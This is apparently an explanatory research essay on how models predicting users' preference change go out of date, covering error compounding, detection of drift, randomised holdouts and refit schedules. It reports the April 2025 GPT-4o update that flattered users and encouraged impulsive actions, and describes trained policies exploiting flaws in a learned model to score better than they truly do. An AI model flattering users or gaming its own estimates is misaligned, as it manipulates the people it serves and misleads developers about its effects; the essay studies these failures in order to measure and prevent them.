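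Suppose the company with the warm assistant decides that ten weeks of use must not raise anyone's liking for warm replies by more than 20 points. A year after launch, it checks the assistant with its original model, which predicts a rise of 1.7 points a week, or 17 over ten weeks, so the assistant passes. But the new users are now late adopters, whose liking rises by 3 points a week, or 30 over ten weeks if that rate holds.

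Updating the average would only make the assistant look safer. More of the users are now experienced, so the true average has fallen to 1.5 points a week, or 15 over ten weeks. To notice the problem, the company would have to check newcomers separately. Even at launch, newcomers were moving 2 points a week, which would have put them exactly at the limit.

The same model can also lead the company to reject a harmless policy. Suppose the company designs an even warmer style that makes everyone move twice as fast, and plans to offer it only to experienced users. The company drops the plan because the model predicts a rise of 34 points, but experienced users would have moved only 10 points.

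If the objective measures change against a reference trajectory, the reference can also go out of date. Suppose the company estimated before launch that people using a plain assistant would come to like warmth 2 points more over ten weeks. Since then, warm assistants have become common elsewhere, and the true figure is now 12. If liking for warmth rises by 17 points among users of the company's own assistant, the company would use the old reference to attribute 15 of those points to its assistant, which caused only 5. If the outside trend had instead made people like warmth less, an outdated reference could hide most of the assistant's influence. The errors cancel only if the model is wrong by the same amount about the plain assistant and the company's own.

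### How small errors add up

An early error in a simulated run can carry through to every later step. The simulation lemma, from reinforcement learning, bounds how far a long forecast can go wrong as a result.

Suppose that the model's prediction of a user's next state is off by at most *d* in *total variation*. This means that the model and the truth never differ by more than *d* on the probability of any event. Imagine a real user and a simulated one who start in the same state. At each step, there is a chance of at most *d* that they part ways, so after *t* steps they have parted with a probability of at most *td*. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, being in the wrong state costs at most 1 per step. Over *H* steps, the predicted total can therefore be wrong by up to

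0 + *d* + 2*d* + … + (*H* − 1)*d* = *dH*(*H* − 1)/2

The error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When *d* is 0.02, the error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, and at most 24.5 out of a possible 50 over fifty steps.

This sum overcounts, because a simulated user who has already parted from the real one can't part again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected for this and proved a smaller bound:

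*H* − (1 − (1 − *d*)^*H*)/*d*

The table compares the two, and adds a model whose error has grown to 0.05:

| Largest possible error in the total | Ten steps (maximum total 10) | Fifty steps (maximum total 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple bound, *d* = 0.02 | 0.9 | 24.5 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound, *d* = 0.02 | 0.85 | 18.2 |
| Simple bound, *d* = 0.05 | 2.25 | 61.25 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound, *d* = 0.05 | 2.0 | 31.5 |

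At 61.25, the simple bound is larger than the whole possible total, so it no longer says anything useful.

All of these figures describe the worst case. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches their bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved. In the example, the true process gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model wrongly includes a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state that gives no reward. The model's mistakes are all in the same direction and none is undone. With real users, some mistakes would probably cancel out, and others would fade if people's tastes tended to return to what they were.

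In other ways the bound is too optimistic, because it requires the model to be accurate in the situations the new policy leads to. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a forecast is reliable if the one-step error is small in those situations. A model whose error is 0.02 on last year's records might do much worse with a new policy and this year's users.

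The figures above also assume that the developer knows the correct reward for each state. In an anti-manipulation objective, the reward comes from the dynamics model too, so a stale model can be wrong about both which states users will reach and how acceptable those states are.

### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy in effect compares a very large number of candidate policies and keeps the one with the best estimated score. Each estimate is the true score plus an error, so training favours candidates whose errors improve their estimated scores.

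Suppose 100 candidate policies would each move users by 20 points, but the model's forecasts range from 15 to 25. If the developer picks the policy with the lowest forecast, the model will have underestimated its effect by about 5 points. If the model goes out of date and its forecasts spread to between 10 and 30, the lowest forecast will be about 10 points too low. The model's errors still average zero across all 100 policies, but the developer picks one of the largest underestimates by choosing the lowest forecast.

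*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some risk of this kind is very hard to avoid. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Suppose developers can vary a policy's probabilities continuously, even over a small range. Then a model that distinguishes between any of these policies must either agree with reality about every pair or get at least one pair backwards, so its only mistakes can't be ties between policies that really differ. This remains true if developers consider only policies that are close to the best.

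The theorem doesn't say how large the mistake is, and a tiny one may not matter. The paper therefore also works out when a model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than some amount ε in each direction. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is guaranteed if the policy plans no further ahead than

(1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/*d*)) / 2

steps. "How far ahead" here means the effective horizon, which is longer the less the policy discounts future rewards. For an ε of 1, the guarantee covers about 8 steps when *d* is 0.02, and 6 steps when *d* is 0.04. To cover 100 steps, *d* would have to be about 0.0001. This is awkward for an anti-manipulation objective, because preferences may take months to change, and a policy that looks only a few steps ahead would ignore most of the change.

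Lobel and Parr also show that the loss from choosing the wrong policy is at most twice the largest forecasting error, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the developer chooses. With a *d* of 0.02, the loss could be as much as 1.7 out of 10 over ten steps, or 36.4 out of 50 over fifty steps.

### How wrong was a fresh model?

Carroll and colleagues trained some policies on the learned model and others directly on the simulated users, and compared each policy's estimated score with its true one. In each case, one policy pursued engagement alone, while another pursued the penalised objective. This table gives each policy's total on the three terms of that objective, averaged over 1,000 runs:

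| Policy | Trained on | Estimated score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised | Learned model | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Unpenalised | Simulated users | 8.91 | 6.33 |
| Penalised | Learned model | 15.15 | 15.52 |
| Penalised | Simulated users | 14.87 | 16.05 |

The estimate was more than double the true score for the unpenalised policy trained on the learned model, but nearly right for the penalised one.

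The unpenalised policy's exploitation of flaws in the model explains little of the 3.81-point overestimate. The policy was trained only to maximise engagement, which the model estimated almost exactly, at 6.49 against a true 6.40. Most of the overestimate, 3.31 points, came from a term the policy wasn't trained to maximise, which is how much users would have enjoyed their choices if their preferences had developed naturally. The model estimated this at 1.48, but the true figure was −1.83. The model also overrated the unpenalised policy trained directly on the simulated users, which had never had a chance to exploit the model.

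In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that their network did somewhat worse than at its other tasks when estimating how a user's preferences would have developed under a different policy. They suggest this is partly because it had only a rough estimate of each user's starting preferences. This weakness is worrying because the reference trajectory depends on this kind of counterfactual estimate.

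The engagement figures are a clearer sign of what training on an imperfect model does. The unpenalised policy trained on the simulated users achieved an engagement of 7.49, but the model estimated only 5.58. The model therefore ranked it below the unpenalised policy trained on the model, although it was actually better. The model also misranked the two penalised policies, scoring the one trained on the model 0.28 higher when its actual engagement was 0.53 lower. In both cases, training had fitted the policy to the model better than to the users.

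The second mistake was small, and the model always ranked both penalised policies well above both unpenalised ones, so a developer could have used it to decide whether to include the penalty. But developers often have to choose between policies that differ much less, and even this fresh model could rank those in the wrong order.

Drift could make both problems worse. Carroll and colleagues didn't test what would happen if the mix of users or the law changed after training, but they warn that their estimates could become less accurate if a new policy produces histories very different from those in the training data. The estimated gap between the two policies trained on the model was about 8 points, so it would take a good deal of extra error to reverse their ranking, though very little might be enough to reverse the ranking of two similar policies.

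### What happens with simulated users

No published study appears to have measured how stale a deployed assistant's model of preference change becomes. The closest experiments use simulated users, language models that play the user in conversations with an assistant. These models predict what people will type, and most of the experiments test models that were inaccurate from the start.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied very little. The agent's reward rose faster and higher than with a more varied user. But when a different language model played the user, the agent's performance improved at first and then declined as training continued, because the agent was learning the quirks of one simulated user at the expense of the task. The same could happen with a stale dynamics model, where the training score might rise because the agent is adapting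 to habits that users no longer have.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this kind of failure with people. They trained an assistant with a language model that they had only prompted to act like a user. In conversations with that simulated user, training raised the assistant's score from automated judges from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They then asked 283 people to compare pairs of assistants on writing tasks. People preferred the trained assistant to the original 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real conversations instead, the resulting assistant beat the original 58.1% of the time.

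A poor model of users can also make a system look safer or more useful than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which volunteered more information and never became truly frustrated.

Suh and colleagues also ran something close to a test of staleness. They trained their better simulated user on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They built a second from conversations with different assistants in a different period, and used it only for testing. Training with the first simulated user raised the assistant's score from 60.9 to 82.5 when tested with that same user. When tested with the second, the same training raised the score from 61.1 to 82.8. The scores from the two users aren't strictly comparable, but there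 is no sign that the gain depended on the period.

That is mild evidence against the idea that models of users go stale quickly. However, the simulated conversations lasted at most five exchanges, and the judges scored how well the assistant met the user's request. So the way people's preferences develop over months could have changed completely without affecting the result.

### The GPT-4o update

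A related failure occurred in a real assistant, ChatGPT, in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the company's automated tests had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

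OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. So this is a case of leaving change out of the calculation rather than relying on an outdated model of it. Neither statement mentions a model that predicted how users would change. The statements also don't show that the update altered anyone's preferences. OpenAI recognised the problem within days, from early usage and feedback.

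One part of the account does resemble staleness, because people's use of ChatGPT had changed faster than OpenAI's checks. OpenAI wrote that people were using it for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. A dynamics model fitted a year earlier might also have had few records of how people respond when an assistant agrees with everything they say about their marriage or their health.

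## How can staleness be detected and its cause identified?

Developers can check whether a dynamics model still predicts what users do by taking last week's conversations, hiding each user's next choice, and comparing that choice with the model's prediction. If the predictions have become worse since launch, something has changed. But last week's choices all came from people using the current policy, so Lucas's objection applies here too: a model can be right about that policy and wrong about the next one.

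Lee and Zrnic separate the two kinds of accuracy by writing a model's error as a function of both the model under test and the model whose deployment produced the test data. For a dynamics model, the policy produces the data. Suppose an assistant gives warm replies 95% of the time and plain ones otherwise, and the dynamics model's predictions are off by 1 percentage point after a warm reply and by 20 after a plain one. On last week's log, the average error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 points, which looks fine. Under a new policy that gives plain replies half the time, the average error would be 10.5 points.

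Developers could catch this error by scoring the plain replies separately, but only because the current policy gives some. These occasional replies show how people react to a single plain reply, but not how people would change over ten weeks of them.

Prediction error can even fall while the system is changing its users. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) simulated data streams in which a classifier's own predictions made some kinds of case more common. DDM, a standard drift detector that raises an alarm when a model makes more errors, missed the induced drift in every scenario because the feedback didn't increase the classifier's errors and sometimes reduced them. DDM would also miss the change if a recommender made its users easier to predict.

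A better test is whether people now respond differently in the same situation. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) applies such a test to fraud records by training a classifier to tell older records from newer ones, then checking whether it does better when it is also given each record's fraud label. It didn't, which suggests that the link between a record's features and fraud had stayed the same. For an assistant, developers would give the classifier a user's history and the assistant's reply, then check whether adding what the user did next helps it tell last year from this year. If it does, people with similar histories are responding differently to similar replies. But this test also covers only the kinds of reply that the assistant gave in both years.

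### When changes cancel out

In the example of the warm assistant, the average weekly rise in liking for warmth fell only from 1.7 points to 1.5 because two larger changes partly cancelled. The company can measure each of them by splitting the fall into a part due to the changed mix of users and a part due to changed rates within each group. If *w*ᵢ is again a group's share of users, *r*ᵢ is its weekly rise at launch, and *w*ᵢ′ and *r*ᵢ′ are the same quantities a year later, the change in the average is exactly

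Σᵢ (*w*ᵢ′ − *w*ᵢ)(*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ′)/2 + Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ′ − *r*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ′)/2

The first sum multiplies each change in share by the average of the old and new rates. The second multiplies each change in rate by the average of the old and new shares.

| | Share of users | Weekly rise | Effect of changed share | Effect of changed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomers | 80% → 40% | 2 → 3 | −0.4 × 2.5 = −1.0 | 1 × 0.6 = +0.6 |
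| Experienced users | 20% → 60% | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.8 | +0.6 |

So the fall of 0.2 consists of a fall of 0.8 from the changed mix and a rise of 0.6 from newcomers' faster movement.

Using averages of old and new values is a convention. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in a model's average performance by first changing the mix under the old law, then changing the law for the new mix. Applied to the company's figures, that order gives −0.6 and +0.4. The reverse order gives −1.0 and +0.8, and the table's figures lie halfway between the two. All three versions show that newcomers are moving faster.

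The split also depends on choosing the right groups. If the company had divided its users by country, it might have found nothing. The same paper therefore proposes SHIFT, a method that searches for subgroups in which a model has become much worse. An expert must decide in advance how small a subgroup and how small a decline are worth reporting, because a search through thousands of subgroups would otherwise turn up many that look bad by chance.

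Recent users can also seem to be at lower risk than they are, because some effects take months to appear. Suppose 10% of people who start using an assistant come to want constant reassurance within a year, and 40% of these cases appear in the first three months. The rate will then be 10% among people who started a year ago and 4% among people who started three months ago, even though both groups face the same risk.

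Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, proved that more data can make this mistake more certain. They studied ADWIN, a popular detector that compares older data with newer data and discards the older data when they differ. With enough data, it keeps only the youngest cohort, whose figures are the least complete. The remedy is to divide each cohort's rate by the share of its cases that should have appeared by now, which here gives 4% ÷ 0.4 = 10%. Correcting for unfinished outcomes cut the error in predicted rates by 73% on records of small-business loans and by 91% on records of federal civil cases.

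The usual correction assumes that cases appear at the same speed in every cohort. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, events arrive 30% faster in a new cohort than in an older one, but the new cohort's rate after seven years is 10% lower. With two years of data, the correction puts the new cohort's rate 7% higher. A company could likewise conclude that a new assistant makes more people dependent than the old one when it makes fewer people dependent but does so sooner.

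### Why logs can't separate tenure, date and cohort

Suppose the company tracks three monthly cohorts from January to March and finds these weekly rises in liking for warmth:

| Joined in | January | February | March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| February | | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| March | | | 2.0 |

Two explanations fit every number in the table. People may respond less as they get used to the assistant, by 0.1 for each month of tenure. Or tenure may have no effect, and everyone's response may be falling by 0.1 a month because the public is tiring of warm AI, while each new cohort is more responsive than the last by 0.1. For the February cohort in March, the first explanation gives 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 and the second gives 2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.9.

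This happens because tenure equals today's date minus the sign-up date. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, analyses the same problem in surveys that question people repeatedly, where answering once can change a person's later answers. He writes the average answer of the cohort that entered at time *e*, at date *t*, as

α(*t*) + *g*(*e*) + τ(*s*), with *s* = *t* − *e* + 1

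where α is the effect of the date, *g* the effect of the cohort and τ the effect of tenure. Now add any amount *m* to the tenure effect for each extra month of tenure, add *m* to the cohort effect for each later month of joining, and subtract *m* from the date effect for each later month. The three adjustments always cancel, so every average stays the same. Data from a million more users wouldn't help. Demographers have the same difficulty with age, date and year of birth, as *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains.

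The two explanations make the same forecast if all the trends continue, but different forecasts once a trend stops. For example, if the second explanation is right, newcomers' response will start to fall when the company runs out of ever more responsive customers. The first explanation doesn't predict that fall. The explanations also give different causes for the change, since getting used to this assistant is induced drift, while a general weariness with AI may come from outside.

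Logs can reveal bends in the effect of tenure, because adding or subtracting straight lines can't create or remove a bend. If people's response drops quickly for two months and slowly after that, the logs will show that the decline has slowed. But Okubo proves that the logs can't show that it has stopped, because a steady decline and a flat line are both straight. His result assumes that the three effects simply add up and that nobody leaves, and even less is certain without those assumptions.

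### What breaks the tie

One solution is to assume that tenure stops mattering after some point, say six months. Any change among people who have used the assistant for longer than that must then come from the date, which lets developers estimate the other two trends. Developers can't confirm this assumption from the log, so they need some other reason to believe it.

A weaker assumption, that successive monthly cohorts differ by no more than 0.02, puts the effect of tenure in the table between −0.08 and −0.12 a month. Okubo recommends reporting how large the difference between cohorts would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Here, a difference of 0.1 a month would be enough, because tenure might then have no effect.

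The company could also try to measure how cohorts differ by asking everyone at sign-up about a fact that won't change later, such as whether they had used a chatbot before. Using the assistant can't have affected these answers. But the company would still have to assume how past chatbot use is related to users' response to warmth.

Breaks in use can also help. The US Current Population Survey interviews a household monthly for four months, stops for eight, then interviews it for four more, so nine months pass between the fourth and fifth interviews. If each interview changes people's answers by a fixed amount, their answers should change as much over those nine months as between any other two consecutive interviews. If the change depends on time instead, it should be nine times as large. Okubo shows that this comparison works with at least ten consecutive monthly cohorts, whereas an evenly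 spaced survey can't identify either the per-interview or the per-month rate of change. A company could similarly pause its assistant for randomly chosen users, but their response might recover during the break, which neither account allows for.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these assumptions. If chance decides who gets the warm assistant, the two groups have the same mix of sign-up dates and live through the same events, so a later difference between them must come from the assistant.

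### How Google measured ads blindness

Companies often use A/B tests, which randomly give one group of users the current version of a product (A) and another group a new version (B). In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why running such a test for months wasn't enough to tell whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, in Google search made them less inclined to click on ads in general, an effect they call ads blindness. Most of the difference between the groups came from the immediate effect of seeing different ads. Small changes in that effect, due to the season or an update elsewhere in the system, could be larger than the slower change in people's inclination to click, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with a model.

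Google measured how past exposure affects clicking by showing one group of people version A for months and another group version B, then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked came from what they had seen before.

This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google added a second one. Each day, it drew a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who normally saw A, showed them B for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw B that day, but they differed in their past exposure to it. By repeating the comparison, Google could track the change as it happened.

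Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's inclination to click moved towards a new level and roughly followed a curve of the form

change after *d* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*kd*))

where *L* is the final change and *k* is a speed that was about the same for all ten. The formula helps with tests that end early. If half the change normally happens within 30 days, a 1% fall in clicking by day 30 implies a fall of about 2% in the end. Without such a curve, a company can't read the long-term effect off a test in which the effect is still moving on the last day, as *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) points out.

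Google also wanted to predict *L* without running a long study each time. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on, as measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Both measures can be taken in a short test, so Google built a model that uses them to predict the long-term change. It used the model to choose objectives for its ads system, which makes the model similar to a dynamics model, but simpler. The research also led Google to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years.

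The model had very few data points, because each one was a study of about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that several of these studies tested similar changes, so an ordinary check on held-out studies could make the model look more accurate than it was. The model covered many changes to which ads appeared, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. This is a reason for caution about assistants, because a new version may change tone, memory and abilities at once.

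Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used the daily design with about a million members in each group that always saw the same density of ads. The added effect of long exposure was much smaller than the immediate effect, and most of it was still growing after three months. Daily users settled quickly, while people who rarely visited took longer to change. A model that assumes everyone changes at the same speed would therefore forecast change too slow for some people and too fast for others.

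For an assistant, this kind of experiment could test a dynamics model directly. The company could randomly give new users either warm or plain replies for ten weeks, then give both groups plain replies for a few days, measure the gap in how much they like warmth, and compare it with the gap the model had already forecast. If the forecast was right for people who joined in spring and wrong for people who joined in autumn, either the law has changed or different people are joining. The method may be less clean than it was for ads, because people whose friendly assistant suddenly turns plain may react to the switch itself, while few people notice a day of slightly different ads.

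### Facebook's users without ads

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users that a company keeps on an older system, or without some feature, for comparison. Since 2013, Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users almost free of ads, assigning people at random when they sign up. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used this group to test whether years of ads had made Facebook less valuable to people. In 2022, they surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries and offered each a random sum, between $5 and $100 in the US, to give up Facebook for a month. A small share of participants then actually received the offer.

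The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to stay off Facebook, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the study would probably have detected a difference above $3.18. Yet people with ads had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey. A company that measured liking by time spent would have concluded that ads made people like Facebook less, which the survey answers didn't support.

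Facebook assigns people to one of two groups when they sign up, so researchers can compare the groups at any tenure without confusing tenure with date or cohort. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no detectable difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook, whether users were new, medium-term or long-term. In both groups, people who had used Facebook longer valued it more. This could be because using it had made it more valuable to them, or because people who valued it less had left.

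Long experiments can produce different results from short ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month study of audio ads on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long test would have suggested.

### What a holdout can miss

Holdouts are expensive. Facebook had 2.9 billion users in 2022, so its holdout meant forgoing most of the ad revenue from over 14 million people. A company with an assistant would have to keep an old version running and secure for years, for users who might be better off with the new one. Testing a suspect policy raises the opposite ethical problem, because it exposes people to a system that the company thinks may manipulate them. The company can limit the harm by keeping the group small and ending the test early, but both make slow changes harder to detect.

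Departures can also undo the benefit of random assignment. Facebook's survey covered only people who had been active in the past month, so it couldn't reach anyone ads had driven away. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes a case in which clicks per active user rise at first but end up unchanged, while total engagement falls because people have left. A company can measure total use across everyone it originally assigned, but to measure preferences it would have to find the people who left and ask them. Users who rely on the system may also refuse to join the holdout, as METR found when programmers wouldn't work without AI.

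People in a holdout also talk to people outside it. Suppose liking for warmth rises by 17 points among the company's users and by 12 in a holdout with a plain assistant. The company would conclude that its warm assistant caused 5 points of the rise. But if 4 of the holdout's 12 points came from contact with friends who use the warm assistant, and friends affected users just as much, the launch caused 9. Launching in some cities before others would measure more of this influence, because most friends in a city would get the assistant at the same time, but comparing a few cities is much less precise than comparing millions of people.

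Other organisations also respond to a launch. Hohnhold and colleagues note that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers and publishers react. An assistant's rivals might copy its warm style, which would change the holdout group too.

### Telling induced from outside drift

If holdout users have little contact with other users, the change in their preferences gives an estimate of outside drift, and any extra change among other users gives an estimate of the drift the system induces. Without a holdout, developers can vary the system over time and check whether the drift changes with it.

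CheckerBoard, a method from Gower-Winter and colleagues, divides the range of a feature, such as a loan applicant's income, into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the real model would have predicted. It swaps the predictions at set intervals. If approving loans attracts more applicants of the same kind, cases in a block should become more common while the block gets approvals and less common after the swap. Drift from outside causes should not follow the timing of the swaps, so changes that do follow it suggest that the predictions are causing them.

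In simulations, the method raised false alarms in at most 20% of runs without induced drift. Longer periods between swaps made induced drift easier to detect because the feedback had more time to build up. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. The method also worked on two real datasets to which Gower-Winter and colleagues had added artificial feedback, but it failed on a third, in which only 0.17% of cases belonged to one of the two classes. They had no real data with known induced drift to test it on.

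An assistant could switch between warm and plain replies on a similar schedule, with users randomly assigned to start with one or the other. The period is hard to choose. If a liking for warmth takes months to build up or fade, swapping every two weeks would blur the effect, but over several months, outside events are more likely to interfere. The swaps should also start soon after launch, because in the simulations a deployed classifier could bring its data to a stable point, after which there was no induced drift left to find.

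CheckerBoard requires some deliberately wrong predictions, which Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge may be unethical. Other methods, such as ADWIN, only observe. ADWIN sometimes detected induced drift better than CheckerBoard did, but its alarm is the same whatever the cause. The alarm may be enough reason to refit the model, but developers can't tell from it whether a different policy would have prevented the change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) found in simulations that changes with different causes leave different patterns in the data and in a model's accuracy. These patterns could help developers decide which explanation to test first, though a real log may reflect several causes at once.

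## How often should the model be refit?

When a dynamics model has gone out of date, developers can refit it to newer data. Daily refits would waste money, but if developers waited two years between refits, the forecasts would be bad for long stretches. The best interval depends on how fast users are drifting, what a refit costs, how much data arrives and how long developers have to wait to see whether a forecast came true.

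### The simplest rule

Suppose a refit costs *c*, counting computing, staff time and safety tests, and makes the model fully accurate again. After that, the weekly loss from wrong forecasts grows by *k* every week. If the company refits every *n* weeks, the loss climbs from 0 to *kn* and averages *kn*/2, so the total cost per week is

*c*/*n* + *kn*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at *c*/*n*² = *k*/2, which gives

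*n* = √(2*c*/*k*)

With a *c* of 50 and a *k* of 1, the best interval is 10 weeks. If the loss grows four times as fast, so that *k* is 4, it falls to 5 weeks. The table shows the cost of other choices when *k* is 1:

| Weeks between refits | Refitting, per week | Wrong forecasts, per week | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the total by only a quarter. Because of the square root, a company that misjudges *k* by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, so a rough estimate of *k* is often good enough.

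To estimate *k*, the company can keep old versions of its dynamics model and test them all on this month's data. If the version from three months ago does worse than last month's, the difference gives an idea of how fast the model ages. But this measures ageing under past launches. If the next launch suddenly changes how users respond, the loss will jump instead of growing steadily, and a schedule based on the old *k* will be too slow.

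### How far back should the data go?

Developers also have to choose which data to refit on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes between using a sliding window, which drops old records as new ones arrive, and using the full history. Old records reduce noise, but they reflect people's past preferences.

Suppose the company wants to estimate one number, such as how far newcomers' liking for warm replies rises in a week. It gets *m* measurements a week, each with variance *s*², and averages the last *w* weeks of them. The noise in the average has variance *s*²/(*mw*). If the true number drifts by *v* a week, the oldest measurements are off by about *vw*, which adds a squared error of up to *v*²*w*². The sum of the two,

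*s*²/(*mw*) + *v*²*w*²

is smallest when

*w*³ = *s*²/(2*mv*²)

If *s*² is 1, *m* is 5 and *v* is 0.01, then *w*³ is 1,000 and the best window is 10 weeks. This is a cautious estimate because it treats every measurement as if it were as old as the oldest. The average measurement is only half that old, and using its age instead gives a window of about 16 weeks.

More data allows a shorter window. With eight times as many measurements a week, the best window in the example halves to 5 weeks. A small group of users, such as people over 65, needs a longer window than a large group if both drift at the same speed. A single window for everyone will therefore be too short for some groups or too long for others.

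The company can choose how often to refit the model separately from how many weeks of data to train it on. For example, it could refit every week on the last ten weeks of data, but each version would share nine-tenths of its data with the previous one, so the two would usually differ little.

### Is the next refit worth it?

In practice, the loss doesn't grow in a straight line, and some refits help more than others. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat each period as a separate decision to refit or keep the current model. If *c* is the cost of a refit, *e* the cost of a wrong prediction and *N* the number of predictions per period, they divide everything by *eN* and minimise

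ρ × (number of refits) + Σₜ (error rate in period *t* of the latest model)

where ρ is *c*/(*eN*). Suppose a refit costs $6,400, and the company makes 10,000 forecasts a month and loses $1 on each wrong one. Then ρ is 0.64, so a refit pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points for eight months.

For an anti-manipulation objective, *e* is hard to set, because a wrong forecast may mean that the assistant changes someone in a way they wouldn't have wanted, and this harm has no market price. On one dataset, Regol and colleagues found that their method tolerated quite large errors in ρ, but a company that undervalues this harm will still tend to refit too rarely.

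They also derive an upper limit on the number of refits worth making over *T* periods. If using data one period newer never changes a model's error rate by more than *g*, the best number of refits is at most

*T* − √(ρ/*g*)

Over 12 months, with a ρ of 0.64 and a *g* of 0.01, the limit is 12 − 8 = 4 refits, which can be far above the best number. If the error rate grows by exactly 0.01 a month, a single refit can save at most 0.42, if it comes in month 6 or 7. That is less than its cost of 0.64, so the company should not refit at all that year. The published formula can also give a limit that is slightly too low when refits cost little. If there is only one period, and a refit would cut the error rate by 0.5 at a cost of 0.1, the refit is clearly worthwhile, but the limit is only 0.55. Rounding up to the next whole number fixes this.

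Regol and colleagues choose when to refit by forecasting how accurate each model will be. They test several past models on the data that came after each one, then fit a simple regression to the results. The regression predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it will be used, the gap between the two, and how much the inputs have shifted lately. At each period, the program adds up the predicted costs of refitting and of not refitting. It picks the option with the lower cost in a bad case, defined as the 95th percentile of the forecast.

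One of their tests involved predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall over eight periods. The table compares their method with ADWIN, the drift detector described earlier, and with the best schedule that anyone could have chosen in hindsight:

| | Refits when ρ = 0.1 | Total cost | Refits when ρ = 0.9 | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regol and colleagues' method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
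| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Best in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN refits equally often whether refits are cheap or expensive, because its alarm doesn't depend on their cost. The forecasting method adjusts to the cost, but when refits are cheap, it refits less than half as often as it should. It did best on six of seven datasets over a range of costs.

A company could do the same with a dynamics model if it had saved enough old versions. Regol and colleagues used seven past periods in their main tests. But their regression assumes that models will go out of date much as they did before, and this assumption is most likely to be wrong at a launch.

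### Fixed schedules and alarms

ADWIN did badly when refits were expensive, but an alarm can be based on costs. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes refitting when a *staleness cost* gets too high. In the paper's example, a company predicts house prices for customers who ask only about mansions. If studio flats change in price and mansions don't, the model makes more errors on new sales, but refitting it would do little for these customers.

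For each question *q* that someone asks the model, they therefore weight the model's errors on recent records by how similar each record is to the question:

staleness(*q*) = average over records *x* of [similarity(*q*, *x*) × loss(*x*)]

They sum this over all the questions, then subtract the same sum calculated on the model's training data, so that errors the model made from the start don't count.

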